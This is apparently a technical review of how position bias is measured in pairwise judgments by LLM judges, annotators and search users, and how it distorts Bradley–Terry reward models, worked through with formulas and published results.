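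How precisely the prompt defines a good image can affect order bias much more than the choice of model does. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested judges that compare images and found a gap of 30.2–34.6 points between the two orders, depending on the model. Adding a list of criteria that a model had written without examples reduced the gap only slightly, to 27.8–31.6 points, while criteria developed under human guidance reduced it to 8.9–10.3 points.

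Asking the judge to reason first has mixed effects. In *FiRE*, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were generally more consistent. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that leaving out the written reasoning reduced the most extreme differences between the two orders, even where the average difference grew. This may be because reasoning that starts to favor one response tends to continue that way, turning a slight initial preference into a confident verdict.

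A judge that scores each response alone can't favour one for being shown first or second. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Advantage Regression* that such scores agreed with people more often than comparisons did, even when the comparisons' agreement was averaged over both orders. For GPT-4's judgments of harmlessness, agreement was 79.1% with scores and 55.6% with comparisons. A judge that always picked the same slot would average 50% over both orders, so order effects may explain part of that gap, though GPT-4 may also have applied a different standard when it saw two responses together. Separate scores can have order effects too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges that graded one text at a time and found that they favoured certain positions in the list of possible scores, and that the favoured positions differed between models.

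If a developer measured GPT-4o-mini's position bias on the summaries and corrected for it by subtracting a constant from the second slot's log-odds, the same correction would add to the first slot's existing advantage on the *PRIMEAPE* pairs. An estimate may not stay accurate even for the same model and task. In the records that Żatuchin examined, GPT-3.5 judged the same set of film summaries twice on one day and chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

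## Measuring position bias

Position and quality both influence which response wins a comparison, so measuring position bias means separating the two. The most reliable way is to change a response's position while keeping everything else the same, either by showing the same pair in both orders or by assigning positions at random. When researchers can't run an experiment, they can look for past changes in position that happened for unrelated reasons, or fit a statistical model to records of ordinary comparisons. These last two methods cost less but rely on stronger assumptions.

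### Swap tests

A swap test gives two measures. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the same response wins in both orders. The lean is the share of pairs in which the second slot wins both times minus the share in which the first slot does. Shi and colleagues call these measures "position consistency" and "preference fairness". Their formula for the lean looks more complicated, because it multiplies each slot's number of double wins by that slot's share of all double wins. With f double wins for the first slot and s for the second, it reduces to a plain difference:

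s × s/(s + f) − f × f/(s + f) = s − f.

Two judges can be equally consistent and still lean toward one slot by different amounts. In the MT-Bench results, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro both kept the same winner on 57% of pairs when the answers were swapped, but Haiku leaned toward the second slot by 0.18 and Gemini by 0.30. Assuming the same slot won both times on each of the other pairs, Haiku chose the second slot twice on about 30.5% of pairs and the first slot twice on 12.5%. For Gemini, the figures were about 36.5% and 6.5%.

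Low consistency does not prove bias, since a judge who tosses a coin will also name a different winner after about half of the swaps. Having no overall lean toward either slot doesn't rule out bias either, because a judge may favour the first slot on some kinds of pair and the second on others. To tell bias from random inconsistency, researchers also need repeated judgments of the same pair in the same order.

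Suppose a judge picks response A with probability a when A comes first and with probability b when A comes second. If order has no effect on this pair, a equals b. Two judgments in opposite orders name different winners with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two judgments in the same order disagree with probability 2a(1 − a) if A is first and 2b(1 − b) if A is second, which averages to a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). Subtracting one from the other leaves

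disagreement after a swap − disagreement on a repeat = (a − b)².

Position bias can be measured as the rate at which a judge changes its winner when the responses are swapped, minus the rate at which it does so when the same order is repeated. This difference is zero only if order has no effect, and effects in opposite directions don't cancel because each is squared. For example, suppose one judge picks the better response 70% of the time in either order, while another always gives the same answer when the order is repeated but lets order decide 42% of pairs. Both change their winner after 42% of swaps. The first judge also changes its winner on 42% of repeats and the second on none, so their differences are 0 and 42 percentage points.

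Shi and colleagues ran their three trials of each repeated prompt with the models' randomness setting at 1, so that answers could vary. They report the average share of the most common answer, which they call "repetition stability". This measure makes unsteady judges look more consistent than they are, because a judge choosing at random between two answers would score 0.75 on average. With three trials and two possible answers, the chance that two judgments of the same pair in the same order disagree is 2 × (1 − stability), which allows a rough comparison with the swaps on MT-Bench.

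| Judge | Different winner on a repeat | Different winner after a swap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6% | 18% | 12 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 18% | 10 points |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 24% | 24 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 43% | 21 points |

Order affects GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku about equally, although GPT-4o looks far less biased when judged by consistency alone. About half of Haiku's changed verdicts reflect only its ordinary inconsistency. These figures are approximate because the repeats covered only a sample of the questions. They also don't show how the effect is distributed across pairs. A difference of 10 points could mean that order fully decides one pair in ten, or that it shifts the chance of picking A by 32 points on every pair.

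Some judges give a graded score instead of naming a winner. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, separates the difference between agents from the effect of order in such scores. Its judge scores how much better Agent 2 did than Agent 1, with zero for a tie. When Claude Opus 4.7 was Agent 1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 was Agent 2, the average score for the quality of the end result was −0.39. When the agents swapped positions, it was 0.35. Half the difference between these averages (−0.37) is Haiku's disadvantage regardless of position, and half their sum (−0.02) is the effect of order.

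The largest order effect in ten such checks was 0.04, and Podivilov and colleagues conclude that order is a secondary influence on these scores. Two runs of the same model, GLM-5.1, differed by 0.20 on the end result, so chance differences between runs matter more than order here. But the scores are averages over many tasks, so a judge that favoured Agent 1 on half of them and Agent 2 on the rest would also show an order effect near zero.

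Swap tests work better with language models than with people, who may remember their earlier answer. Showing each order to a different person avoids this, but then differences in taste add to the disagreement.

### Two models for pairs

Consistency and lean describe only the verdicts they are computed from. Predicting how the same judge would handle pairs closer together or further apart in quality requires a model of how position affects its choices.

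The offset model treats position like home advantage in sport. Davidson and Beaver proposed it in 1977 as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, and Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give its form. Each item has a strength π, and the model multiplies the strength of whichever item comes first by a constant γ:

P(first item wins) = γπ₁ / (γπ₁ + π₂).

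Taking logarithms gives the form used for reward models, in which the log-odds that the first response wins equal the difference in scores plus δ, where δ = ln γ. A negative δ means the second slot has the advantage. To fit the model, an analyst chooses the scores and δ so that the predicted number of wins equals the actual number for each item and for the first slot.

The model is still in use. *LLMAdBench* fitted it to people's choices between chatbot responses containing advertisements, adding a term for ties. However, the estimates can be infinite. If the first slot wins every comparison in a small test, a larger δ always fits better, so the calculation never converges. Butler and Whelan give a way to detect such cases before fitting.

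In the share model, already used for skipped reading, a share d of judgments goes to the favoured slot regardless of which response is in it. If a response wins with probability p when the judge weighs both responses, its overall probability of winning is d + (1 − d)p in the favoured slot and (1 − d)p in the other.

*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) uses factorBT, a more general version of the share model. Each worker sometimes answers according to the Bradley–Terry model and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features such as position or page design. Workers differ in how often they react to these features and in how they react. If all workers do so equally often and always react by picking the favoured slot, factorBT becomes the share model.

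The researchers tested FactorBT on 13,856 judgments by 624 workers about which of two passages was harder to read, and added simulated workers who always chose the first passage. FactorBT's rankings stayed accurate even when there were as many simulated workers as real ones, while the other methods' rankings got worse. This test suits a share model, because the simulated workers behave as such a model describes. FactorBT was also the most accurate method without the simulated workers, which is better evidence that some real workers always chose the first passage.

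Moving a response to the favoured slot always raises its chance of winning by d in the share model, but in the offset model the gain shrinks towards zero as the gap in quality between the two responses widens. A researcher can therefore tell the models apart by measuring the gain for pairs with different quality gaps.

### Random assignment

If responses are assigned to slots at random, position bias can be measured without anyone judging the same pair twice. Each language model then faces about the same mix of opponents and prompts in both slots, so any difference between its win rates in the two slots, beyond chance variation, comes from position. The method requires a record of which slot each response was in and enough judgments to average out the chance variation. It measures only the average effect of everything that differs between the slots, including which key is easier to press.

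Copilot Arena, an editor extension that shows two code completions one above the other, assigned their positions this way. It published acceptance rates by position for two models. When programmers accepted one of the two completions, they chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 86.7% of the time if it was on top and 23.4% if it was below. For Gemini Flash, the rates were 85% and 12.8%.

In the offset model, a completion's log-odds of winning are q + δ on top and q − δ below, where q is its advantage over its opponents. Half the difference between the two log-odds is therefore δ. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet,

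δ = ½ × [ln(0.867/0.133) − ln(0.234/0.766)] = ½ × (1.87 + 1.19) ≈ 1.53.

In the share model, d is the difference between the two rates, 0.867 − 0.234 ≈ 0.63. The same calculations for Gemini Flash give δ ≈ 1.83 and d ≈ 0.72.

Neither model fits both sets of rates with a single parameter. Arena did not publish the number of votes for each rate, but if its nine models shared the 10,000 votes equally, each rate would be based on about 1,100. The two values of d would then differ by about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because many votes came from the same people.

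The rates also combine results against many opponents. In the share model, averaging over opponents leaves the difference between the rates at d, so the mix of opponents cannot explain why d differs. In the offset model, lopsided pairs shrink the difference, so an analyst who pools them with close pairs will underestimate δ. The same true offset could therefore look smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet if more of its comparisons were one-sided. Chi and colleagues chose pairs partly to reduce waiting times, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other model probably weren't compared with the same opponents equally often.

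The stopping rule, in which programmers read the bottom completion only if the top one won't do, can also allow for models of different quality. Consider 100 cases in which the opponent's completion is acceptable. Let c be the share of these in which the model's own completion is acceptable too, and let m be how often the model's completions are acceptable relative to its opponents'. When the model is on top, it wins 100m times, and the opponent wins only the 100(1 − c) cases where the model's completion fails. When the model is below, the opponent wins all 100 cases, and the model wins 100(m − c). So

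acceptance rate on top = m / (m + 1 − c), and

acceptance rate below = (m − c) / (m − c + 1).

The table compares all three descriptions. Each has one position parameter that both models share and one quality parameter for each model.

| Completion and slot | Observed | One offset (δ = 1.67) | One share (d = 0.68) | Reading stops early (c = 0.827) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, top | 86.7% | 88.6% | 88.9% | 86.7% |
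| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bottom | 23.4% | 21.5% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini Flash, top | 85.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini Flash, bottom | 12.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% | 12.9% |

The offset and share models miss each rate by about two percentage points, while the stopping rule fits almost exactly, with m at 1.13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.975 for Gemini Flash. But the stopping rule has three parameters fitted to only four rates, so its close fit is weak evidence and probably partly luck. A better model should more often be acceptable when its opponent is, so c should be higher for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for Gemini Flash. Rates for the other seven models would be a much better test.

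If programmers do stop early, the top slot's advantage depends on how often both completions are good enough, which varies with the models and the task. A δ or d measured on one set of models would then describe only that set, and may be wrong for another.

The two models also give different estimates of quality. Without any position effect, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would win about 59% of its comparisons under the offset model and 64% under the share model.

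An error in δ does little harm to the ranking when the order of the items is random. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) fits one δ for a language model that compares items, and shows that an error in δ shifts an item's score only if the item appeared in one slot more often than in the other. With 40 comparisons per item, the share in which an item comes first typically differs from one half by about 8 percentage points. An error of 0.5 in δ would then shift a typical item's score by about 0.08.

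Search engines can randomise too, but this can give users worse results. Suppose an engine swaps the results at ranks 1 and 3 for a random half of searches. The results that started at rank 1 get clicks 30% of the time when they stay there and 12% when they move to rank 3. Under the position-based model, this means users examine rank 3 about 0.4 times as often as rank 1, because the same results, with the same relevance, appear at both ranks.

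Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, measured how much shuffling results worsened Google's email and file-storage search. They used the mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the clicked result, which falls when users have to look further down. Shuffling the top three email results lowered it by 13.9%, and shuffling the top five files lowered it by 31.0%. Swapping only the first two results lowered it by 6.8% for email and 12.4% for files, while swaps further down had no clear effect. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because the two responses usually have no established order for randomising to disrupt.

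### Past changes as experiments

Some search logs contain position changes that were made for other reasons but can be used to measure bias. Companies often run two versions of their ranking software at once and send each search to one of them at random. If one version puts a document at rank 1 and the other at rank 3 for the same query, the random choice of version works like a swap. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) uses such data in a method called intervention harvesting.

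Agarwal and colleagues' method needs the click logs of at least two ranking versions and a way to check where each would have ranked a document. A query needs to occur only once, because the log records the document's rank under the version that was used, and its rank under the other can be computed. If one version handled 900 searches and the other 100, the document had nine times as many chances to appear at the first version's rank. They therefore divide each click by the number of searches handled by the versions that would have put the document at that rank. The ratio of the weighted clicks at two ranks then estimates how often users look at one rank relative to the other. In tests on Google Drive search and a search engine for scientific papers, they found these estimates better than those of existing methods.

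The main condition is that each version receives the same kinds of queries from the same kinds of users. Random assignment guarantees this, but a company that simply replaced an old version with a new one has to assume that its users' searches did not change in the meantime. The method also relies on the position-based model, so it does not account for the other results on the page. Documents that all versions put at the same rank provide no information about position bias.

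A chat company that once changed its rule for placing responses, say by moving its newest model from the left side to the right, could measure the effect of position by comparing that model's win rate before and after the change. This works only if the models, prompts and users stayed the same. A model update released with the new layout would make the comparison useless.

When positions never varied independently of quality, researchers can try to hold quality constant by measuring it separately. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, did this for Viator, a travel site that shows its results in a grid. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the relevance of results from 8,439 searches on a scale from 0 to 100. They then compared click rates across positions for results with the same score, assuming that users always examine the top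 position.

A single downward curve would miss some of the patterns in examination. In the second row, for instance, examination rose by about 10% from the third column to the fourth, which was at the edge of the screen.

This method assumes that, among results with the same score, position is unrelated to relevance. To check this, Petrov and colleagues estimated the effect of position separately for results with fair, good and excellent scores, and got almost the same curve each time. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. If Viator's ranking software used information that GPT-4o-mini did not have, such as past bookings, it could have put better results higher within all three groups. The estimated effect of position would then include the effect of their quality, and the curves could still agree.

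### Estimating quality and position together

The least demanding methods use only ordinary logs and estimate relevance and position bias together. Wang and colleagues used expectation–maximisation (EM) in their study of Google's email and file search. EM alternates between estimating what is missing from the log and updating the model to fit those estimates. Its inputs are the clicks, the ranks and features of each result, such as how well it matches the query.

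Suppose we currently estimate that users examine rank 3 half the time and that the result there is relevant with probability 0.4. The probability of no click is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the result gets no click, the probability that it was relevant but the user never looked is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.25. The probability that the user looked and rejected it is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.375. The procedure calculates these probabilities for every result in the log, averages them to get a new examination rate for each rank, and trains a model to predict relevance from the features. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle, which took about ten rounds on the email data.

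The EM estimates were fairly close to those from random swaps. Wang and colleagues also trained ranking software with each set of estimates. For email, the software improved by 1.95% with the EM estimates and by 2.14% with the random-swap estimates. For files, the random-swap estimates improved it by only 0.15%, and the EM estimates made no real difference.

Agarwal and colleagues object that the procedure needs an accurate model of relevance, which is as hard to build as the ranking software it is meant to improve. If that model is wrong, some of its errors end up in the estimate of position bias.

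Such errors can go unnoticed even when a model fits the data well. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler method that treats position as one more feature for predicting clicks. On the file data, it predicted clicks better than EM did, but its estimates of position bias were further from the experimental ones. When they removed position and ranked results using the remaining features, the rankings were 3.1% worse than those of a model that ignored position bias.

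Two-tower models use one neural network for position and another for the features of the query and result. In the usual version, the log-odds of a click are the sum of the two outputs. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) explains when such a model is not identifiable, meaning that click data can't determine how to divide the sum between position and relevance. If each result appears at only one rank, an analyst can add any amount to the relevance of all the results at that rank and subtract the same amount from the effect of the rank without changing any predicted click probability.

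To separate position bias from relevance, some results have to appear at more than one rank, and these movements have to link all the ranks. If some results move between ranks 1 and 2, and others between 2 and 3, the analyst can compare ranks 1 and 3 through rank 2. But if results only trade places within the top two ranks or within the next two, the analyst can't compare one pair of ranks with the other. *Unidentified and Confounded?* also notes a concern that effective ranking software makes the separation harder, because it tends to put highly relevant results in high positions.

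The same problem arises with two responses. Suppose a company always shows its new model first, and the new model wins 70% of comparisons. In the offset model,

q + δ = ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85.

The new model may be better by 0.85 with no position bias, equally good with an offset of 0.85, or worse with a larger offset. A million more comparisons in the same order would give a more precise estimate of the sum of the quality difference q and the offset δ, but would not separate the two. The second response's lead in HelpSteer2-Preference is ambiguous in the same way unless we know how often the stronger model came second. The company could separate q from δ by collecting a random sample of comparisons in the reverse order. If the new model won 50% of those, its log-odds in the second slot would be q − δ = 0, and both q and δ would be about 0.42.

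Similar responses can substitute for identical ones in estimating position bias. Wang and colleagues point out that EM does not need the same result to appear at several ranks, as long as results with similar features do. A reward model also generalises from features, so in principle one could fit δ along with the scores even if annotators saw each pair only once. This works only if the features capture quality well and responses with similar features appeared in both slots.

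Measuring position bias is even harder when a feature affects both the quality of a response and whether people read it. Chen, Liu and colleagues show in *LBD* that infinitely many combinations of relevance and attention can then explain the same clicks. In the extreme case, a model that rates every result as equally relevant can fit the clicks perfectly by attributing all the differences to attention. Length could cause this problem in pairwise comparisons if long responses are more useful but annotators often don't finish them, and randomising the positions would not solve it.

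## What biased comparisons do to a reward model

Position can affect an ordinary reward model's scores only by changing the win rates the model learns to reproduce. If the developer assigned slots at random, position bias narrows the gap in win rates between good and bad responses. If some kinds of response appeared more often in the favoured slot, the model learns to reward those kinds.

### Random slots shrink the differences

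Suppose response A is one point better than response B, and attentive readers therefore prefer it σ(1) = 73% of the time. In Copilot Arena's early data, 82% of accepted completions were the top one. If the two responses were equally good, that rate would correspond to an offset of δ = 1.5, or to position alone deciding a share d = 0.64 of the choices.

With the offset, A wins σ(1 + 1.5) = 92.4% of the time in the favoured slot and σ(1 − 1.5) = 37.8% in the other. Random assignment puts A in each slot half the time, so it wins 65.1% overall. A Bradley–Terry model that ignores position therefore estimates a difference of ln(0.651/0.349) ≈ 0.62 instead of 1.

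When position decides 64% of comparisons, A wins 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.731 = 90.3% of the time in the favoured slot and 0.36 × 0.731 = 26.3% in the other. A's average win rate across the two slots is 58.3%, which gives a fitted reward difference of only 0.34.

| True difference | Attentive readers prefer A | Win rate, δ = 1.5 | Fitted difference | Win rate, d = 0.64 | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
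| 1 | 73% | 65% | 0.62 | 58% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.37 | 64% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 2.23 | 66% | 0.68 |

The offset reduces a score difference by at most about 0.86, so large differences mostly remain, but the position-driven share of judgments caps them. Even if every attentive reader prefers response A, A loses half of the 64% of judgments that follow the slot. It therefore can't win more than 68% of comparisons, and the fitted difference can't exceed 0.75. As a result, a response with a fatal error scores only slightly below one with a moderate flaw.

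The ranking of the two responses stays the same in both cases, because A's average win rate is 50% when the responses are equally good and rises as A gets better. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this for the offset in *OSCAR*. They also show that balanced slots multiply the fitted difference for close pairs by about 1 − D², where D is the favoured slot's lead between equally good responses. Here D is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, so the factor is about 0.6. For the position-driven share, the factor is 1 − d, or 0.36.

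With more than two responses, the order is preserved for a similar reason. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by how often each one beats the others on average, a voting rule called the Borda count. If slots are random and the bias is the same everywhere, a better response beats every opponent more often than a worse one does, so its average is also higher. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward function that can give any response any score. Real reward models are trained on a sparse sample and must generalise across prompts, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, so the guarantee holds only approximately for them.

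The same shrinkage occurs in analyses of clinical trials. When an analyst leaves out a factor that affects the outcome, randomising the treatment still gives an unbiased estimate of its effect in a linear model. According to *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014), randomisation doesn't ensure this in a logistic model, and the Bradley–Terry model is logistic.

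Liu and colleagues looked for the effect by measuring how strongly the verdicts of 18 LLM judges responded to differences in quality. For Llama 4 Scout, this sensitivity was 0.36 in a fit that ignored position and 0.67 in one that included it. They could calculate the ratio of the two figures for 15 judges, and across those judges it matched 1 − D² almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). They had estimated each judge's position bias on different prompts, so the match shows that the bias was stable across prompt sets. The match is weaker evidence that an offset describes these judges, because for close pairs the two fits would give a ratio near 1 − D² even if the judges followed the share model.

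How much the shrinkage matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Choosing the best of several responses requires only their order. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences, because it weighs them against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If every difference shrinks to 62% of its true size, the penalty is in effect 1.6 times as strong, and the developer can correct for this by lowering the penalty. The ceiling in the last column of the table compresses large differences more than small ones, so no single adjustment can undo it.

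Position bias shrinks the gaps between models in a ranking in the same way. Chi and colleagues fitted Copilot Arena's leaderboard with a Bradley–Terry formula that has no term for position. In the early data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 55% of its comparisons, averaged over both positions. Without position bias, its estimated win rate is 59% if the bias is modeled as an offset, and 64% if it is modeled as a share of choices driven by position.

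For most paid annotation, position bias probably shrinks the reward differences between responses only slightly. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Response 2 won 53% of comparisons. If its lead came entirely from position, reward differences would shrink by less than 1% if position adds a fixed offset to one response's score, and by 6% if position alone decides a share of the comparisons. If the favoured slot won 60% of comparisons between equally good responses, the differences would shrink by 4% and 20% respectively.

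### The price in comparisons

Shrinkage also makes small differences harder to detect. Suppose attentive readers prefer A 55% of the time, and the developer wants enough comparisons to put A's win rate two standard errors above 50%. The standard error of a win rate near one half is 0.5/√n for n comparisons. Without position bias, A's lead over 50% is 0.05, so

n = (2 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 400.

With d = 0.64 and random slots, only 36% of judgments respond to quality, and the lead falls to 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.018. The developer now needs

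n = (2 × 0.5 / 0.018)² ≈ 3,090,

or 7.7 times as many. In general, the multiple is 1/(1 − d)².

A developer who recorded the slots can do better by comparing each verdict with what the slot alone would predict. The favoured slot wins about 82% of the time, so the variance of a single verdict around that prediction is 0.82 × 0.18 ≈ 0.148, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss. The lead is still 0.018, but the noise around it is smaller:

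n = 2² × 0.148 / 0.018² ≈ 1,820.

This is 4.6 times as many comparisons as would be needed without the bias, and the general formula for the ratio is (1 + d)/(1 − d). Recording the slots therefore saves about 40% of the comparisons, but the remaining extra comparisons are still needed because nobody can recover the opinion of an annotator who didn't form one.

An offset of 1.5 requires far fewer additional comparisons. The developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons when ignoring position and 1.7 times as many when modelling it. Modelling position makes the difference easier to detect here, even though it makes the estimate less precise, because the estimate grows by more than its standard error does. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) describes the same puzzle in medicine and notes that it used to discourage researchers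 from adjusting their estimates.

At the much weaker bias of d = 0.06, either method needs about 13% extra comparisons. The calculations apply to close pairs, which need the most comparisons anyway.

### Uneven slots turn position into reward

Now suppose two systems are equally good, but system A appears in the favoured slot 60% of the time. That slot wins 82% of comparisons between equals, so A wins

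0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 56.4%.

The fitted difference is ln(0.564/0.436) ≈ 0.26 in A's favour, although the true difference is zero. The bias can also hide a real disadvantage. With the position-driven share, A would win half its comparisons even if attentive readers preferred it only 32% of the time. With the offset, it would do so if they preferred it 40% of the time.

A reward model can learn the favoured slot's advantage only through features of the text that were more common in that slot. Suppose the favoured slot usually holds the newer of two models, which uses more bulleted lists. When a response with a list meets one without, the list is in the favoured slot 70% of the time. If the favoured slot wins 82% of comparisons and no annotator cares about lists, responses with lists still win 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 63% of these comparisons. The reward model can then learn to add about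 half a point to a response's score for having a list.

Reinforcement learning spreads this bias further, because the policy gets the extra half point for a list on any prompt, including prompts in a product that shows only one answer at a time. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes the general problem, in which a reward model lowers its training loss by relying on attributes that merely accompany the chosen responses. In its example, most chosen responses in the training data flatter the user, and the trained model then fails to rank good responses first when they are not flattering.

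Features other than lists can also correlate with the favoured slot. If an interface shows whichever answer is ready first at the top, the favoured slot will hold more short answers and more answers from fast models. If it sorts models by name, that slot will hold more answers in the style of particular companies. The reward model can use any of these features, and it will rely most on those that best predict the slot.

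When the better response doesn't appear equally often in each position, the imbalance can distort real differences between responses as well as create false ones. Liu and colleagues calculate an example with an offset of 1 in favor of the first response, where the better response appears first only 40% of the time. A model without a position term then recovers 0.53 of the true effect of quality, compared with nearly 0.8 if the positions were balanced. If the better response appeared first 60% of the time, the advantage of going first would roughly cancel the remaining underestimate, and the fitted effect would be about right by coincidence.

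Liu and colleagues point out that showing each model first equally often is not enough to prevent this. If the new model came first on every coding prompt and second on every prose prompt, the reward model would still learn to overrate the new model's style in code and underrate it in prose.

Liu and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true quality of eight systems. The five simulated judges favoured certain positions, lengths and model families, and the order of the responses depended on their length. The researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals for win probabilities using a model that ignored these biases. The intervals contained the true value 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments, but only 36% of the time with 10,000, because they had narrowed around the wrong values. The simulations don't show how much of the error came from position alone.

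### When the bias varies

Randomizing the position of responses preserves their ranking as long as position affects every comparison in the same way. It preserves the ranking less well when position affects some prompts or annotators more than others.

The first problem is bias that varies between prompts. Suppose correctness matters most on long coding prompts, where annotators skip much of the reading and d is 0.64, and a friendly tone matters most on short questions, where they read everything and d is zero. If correctness is truly worth two points and a friendly tone is worth one, the reward model learns 0.56 for correctness and 1 for tone. It still ranks answers correctly within each kind of prompt, but on a prompt where both matter, it scores a friendly wrong answer above a curt correct one.

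Differences in position bias between annotators can reverse a majority preference. Suppose half of the annotators read carefully and prefer a concise answer to a detailed one 60% of the time. The other half would prefer the concise answer only 30% of the time if they read both, but 64% of their judgments depend only on position. Without position bias, the concise answer would win (60 + 30)/2 = 45% of comparisons. With positions randomized, the second group chooses it 0.32 + 0.36 × 0.30 = 42.8% of the time, so it wins 51.4% overall. The detailed answer loses its majority because the group that favors it makes most of its choices by position.

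Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the feedback but not the reward model's input. Their examples include the annotator's identity and the day of the week, and the slot also fits the definition. They show that hidden context is harmless if it adds the same kind of noise to every response, independently for each one. The learned order then matches the order of average quality. But in both cases above, the slot's effect depends on something that also matters to the choice, such as the topic or the annotator's taste.

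The advantage of coming first can even depend on the response. Butler and Whelan describe a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each sports team its own home advantage. An answer with a striking first line might likewise gain more from being read first than a plain one. If two answers are equally good, but the striking one gains 2 log-odds from coming first and the plain one gains 1, the striking answer wins σ(2) = 88% of the time when it comes first and σ(−1) = 27% when it comes second. With random ordering, it still wins 57% of the time overall.

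When position effects are small and presentation order is randomised, variation in those effects does little harm. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, the LLM judge was more sensitive to position on some features than on others. The paper argues that randomising the order keeps almost all of this variation out of the scores, but notes that this protection is inexact and depends partly on the bias being small.

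Ignoring position can change a ranking when the judges are strongly biased. Liu and colleagues combined the verdicts of 20 LLM judges on the MT-Bench questions. Without position terms, the fit ranked the first version of Claude ahead of GPT-4. With a separate position term for each judge, it ranked GPT-4 first, in agreement with a ranking based on 1,689 human votes. The reversal could have come from differences between the judges or from some models appearing in one position more often than the other.

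### What happens when labels are wrong

Unlike these calculations, an experiment by Wu shows how bad labels affect real reward models. It appears in the same paper as the choice-blindness study. Wu took 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two reward models on the result, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

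Wu measured the reward margin, which is the average score of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones. Wu estimated from curves fitted to the results that DeBERTa's margin halves when 16.3% of the labels are swapped, and Gemma's when 32.6% are. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, changed much less, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the damage. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

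The contrast arises because random swaps pull every win rate towards 50% but leave the better response ahead, and accuracy depends only on which response is ahead. For close pairs, swapping a share s of the labels multiplies the fitted margin by 1 − 2s, so the margin should halve at 25%. The two models fall on either side of that figure, so something else about them or their training must matter too. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more errors, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

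Accuracy also doesn't show how many individual rankings change. With 10% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, and with 30% swapped, it ranked 20% differently. Most of these changes must have cancelled out, with some pairs becoming right as others became wrong. The scores also became more strongly correlated with length. When half of the labels were swapped, which leaves no information about quality, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.39.

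Wu then used the pairs' margins to choose which 30% of the labels to swap. Most of the signal survived when the swapped labels came from the pairs with the largest margins, but swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models, and DeBERTa reversed its ranking on 40% of the test pairs. A position offset also affects close pairs most.

But position bias with random slots should do less harm than Wu's targeted swaps. Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, which teaches the model the opposite of what annotators preferred. A label that follows a random slot still matches the annotator's preference half of the time. Under the share model, d = 0.64 with random slots has the same effect as swapping a random 32% of the labels. That is close to the level at which Gemma's margin halved and about twice the level at which DeBERTa's did.

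When a feature such as brevity or the use of lists appears more often in the favoured slot, position bias repeatedly favours that feature in the labels, and a reward model can learn to reward it. Wu's random swaps favour no particular feature, so they provide little evidence about this kind of error. To test for it, a researcher would have to create labels that depend on slots and place some feature in the favoured slot more often.

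Wu also tested whether reward models trained with some labels swapped still chose good responses. Gemma-3n-E4B generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and the model trained on the original labels graded that response. With no labels swapped, the selected response's grade was 0.335 higher than that of a random choice. This gain shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%.

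Every damaged model still gave its picks higher scores when it had more responses to choose from. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores is above the average, but a developer who tracks only the reward would see what looks like steady improvement. The grades come from a model trained on the same imperfect dataset, so they measure agreement with that model rather than quality as people would judge it. Wu didn't run full reinforcement learning, where a policy has many more chances to exploit errors in the scores.

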